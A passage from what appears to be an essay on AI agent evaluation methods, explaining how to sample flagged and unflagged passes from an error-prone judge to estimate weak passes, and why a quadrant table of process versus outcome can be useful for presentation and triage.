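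People should also check a random sample from every cell. Cao and colleagues read only the flagged passes, which reveals false alarms but not misses. In the example with 1,000 passes, suppose people read all 135 flagged passes and find 40 weak ones, then read a random 100 of the 865 unflagged passes and find one more. Scaled up to all 865, that one becomes about nine, so the estimate is 49 weak passes, or 4.9%, with an interval of about 4.2% to 8.7%. This takes 235 readings and gives a narrower interval than reading 235 passes chosen at random from the whole set. The evaluator has to weight each cell by its size, because the combined sample is not a simple random one.

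### Why keep the quadrants?

MacCallum and colleagues think splitting a score into two categories is rarely justified, though they allow that the cases may really fall into two distinct groups. Some process measures have such groups. For example, an agent either obtained a required permission or didn't, so recording this as yes or no loses no information.

In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) accept that grouping continuous scores can help to present data, especially in tables, but consider it unnecessary for statistical analysis. A quadrant table works well for presentation because most readers will understand "28 of 70 passes were weak" more quickly than a correlation. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of heart patients, says that cut-offs fixed in advance can be a reasonable compromise when there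 are few events, because a more flexible model may be unstable. An evaluation with five weak passes is in a similar position.

Some decisions also require a cut-off, such as which passes to read when a team can't read all 1,000. Even with the error-prone judge in the example, the team would find 40 of the 50 weak passes by reading the 135 flagged ones, about a seventh of the work.
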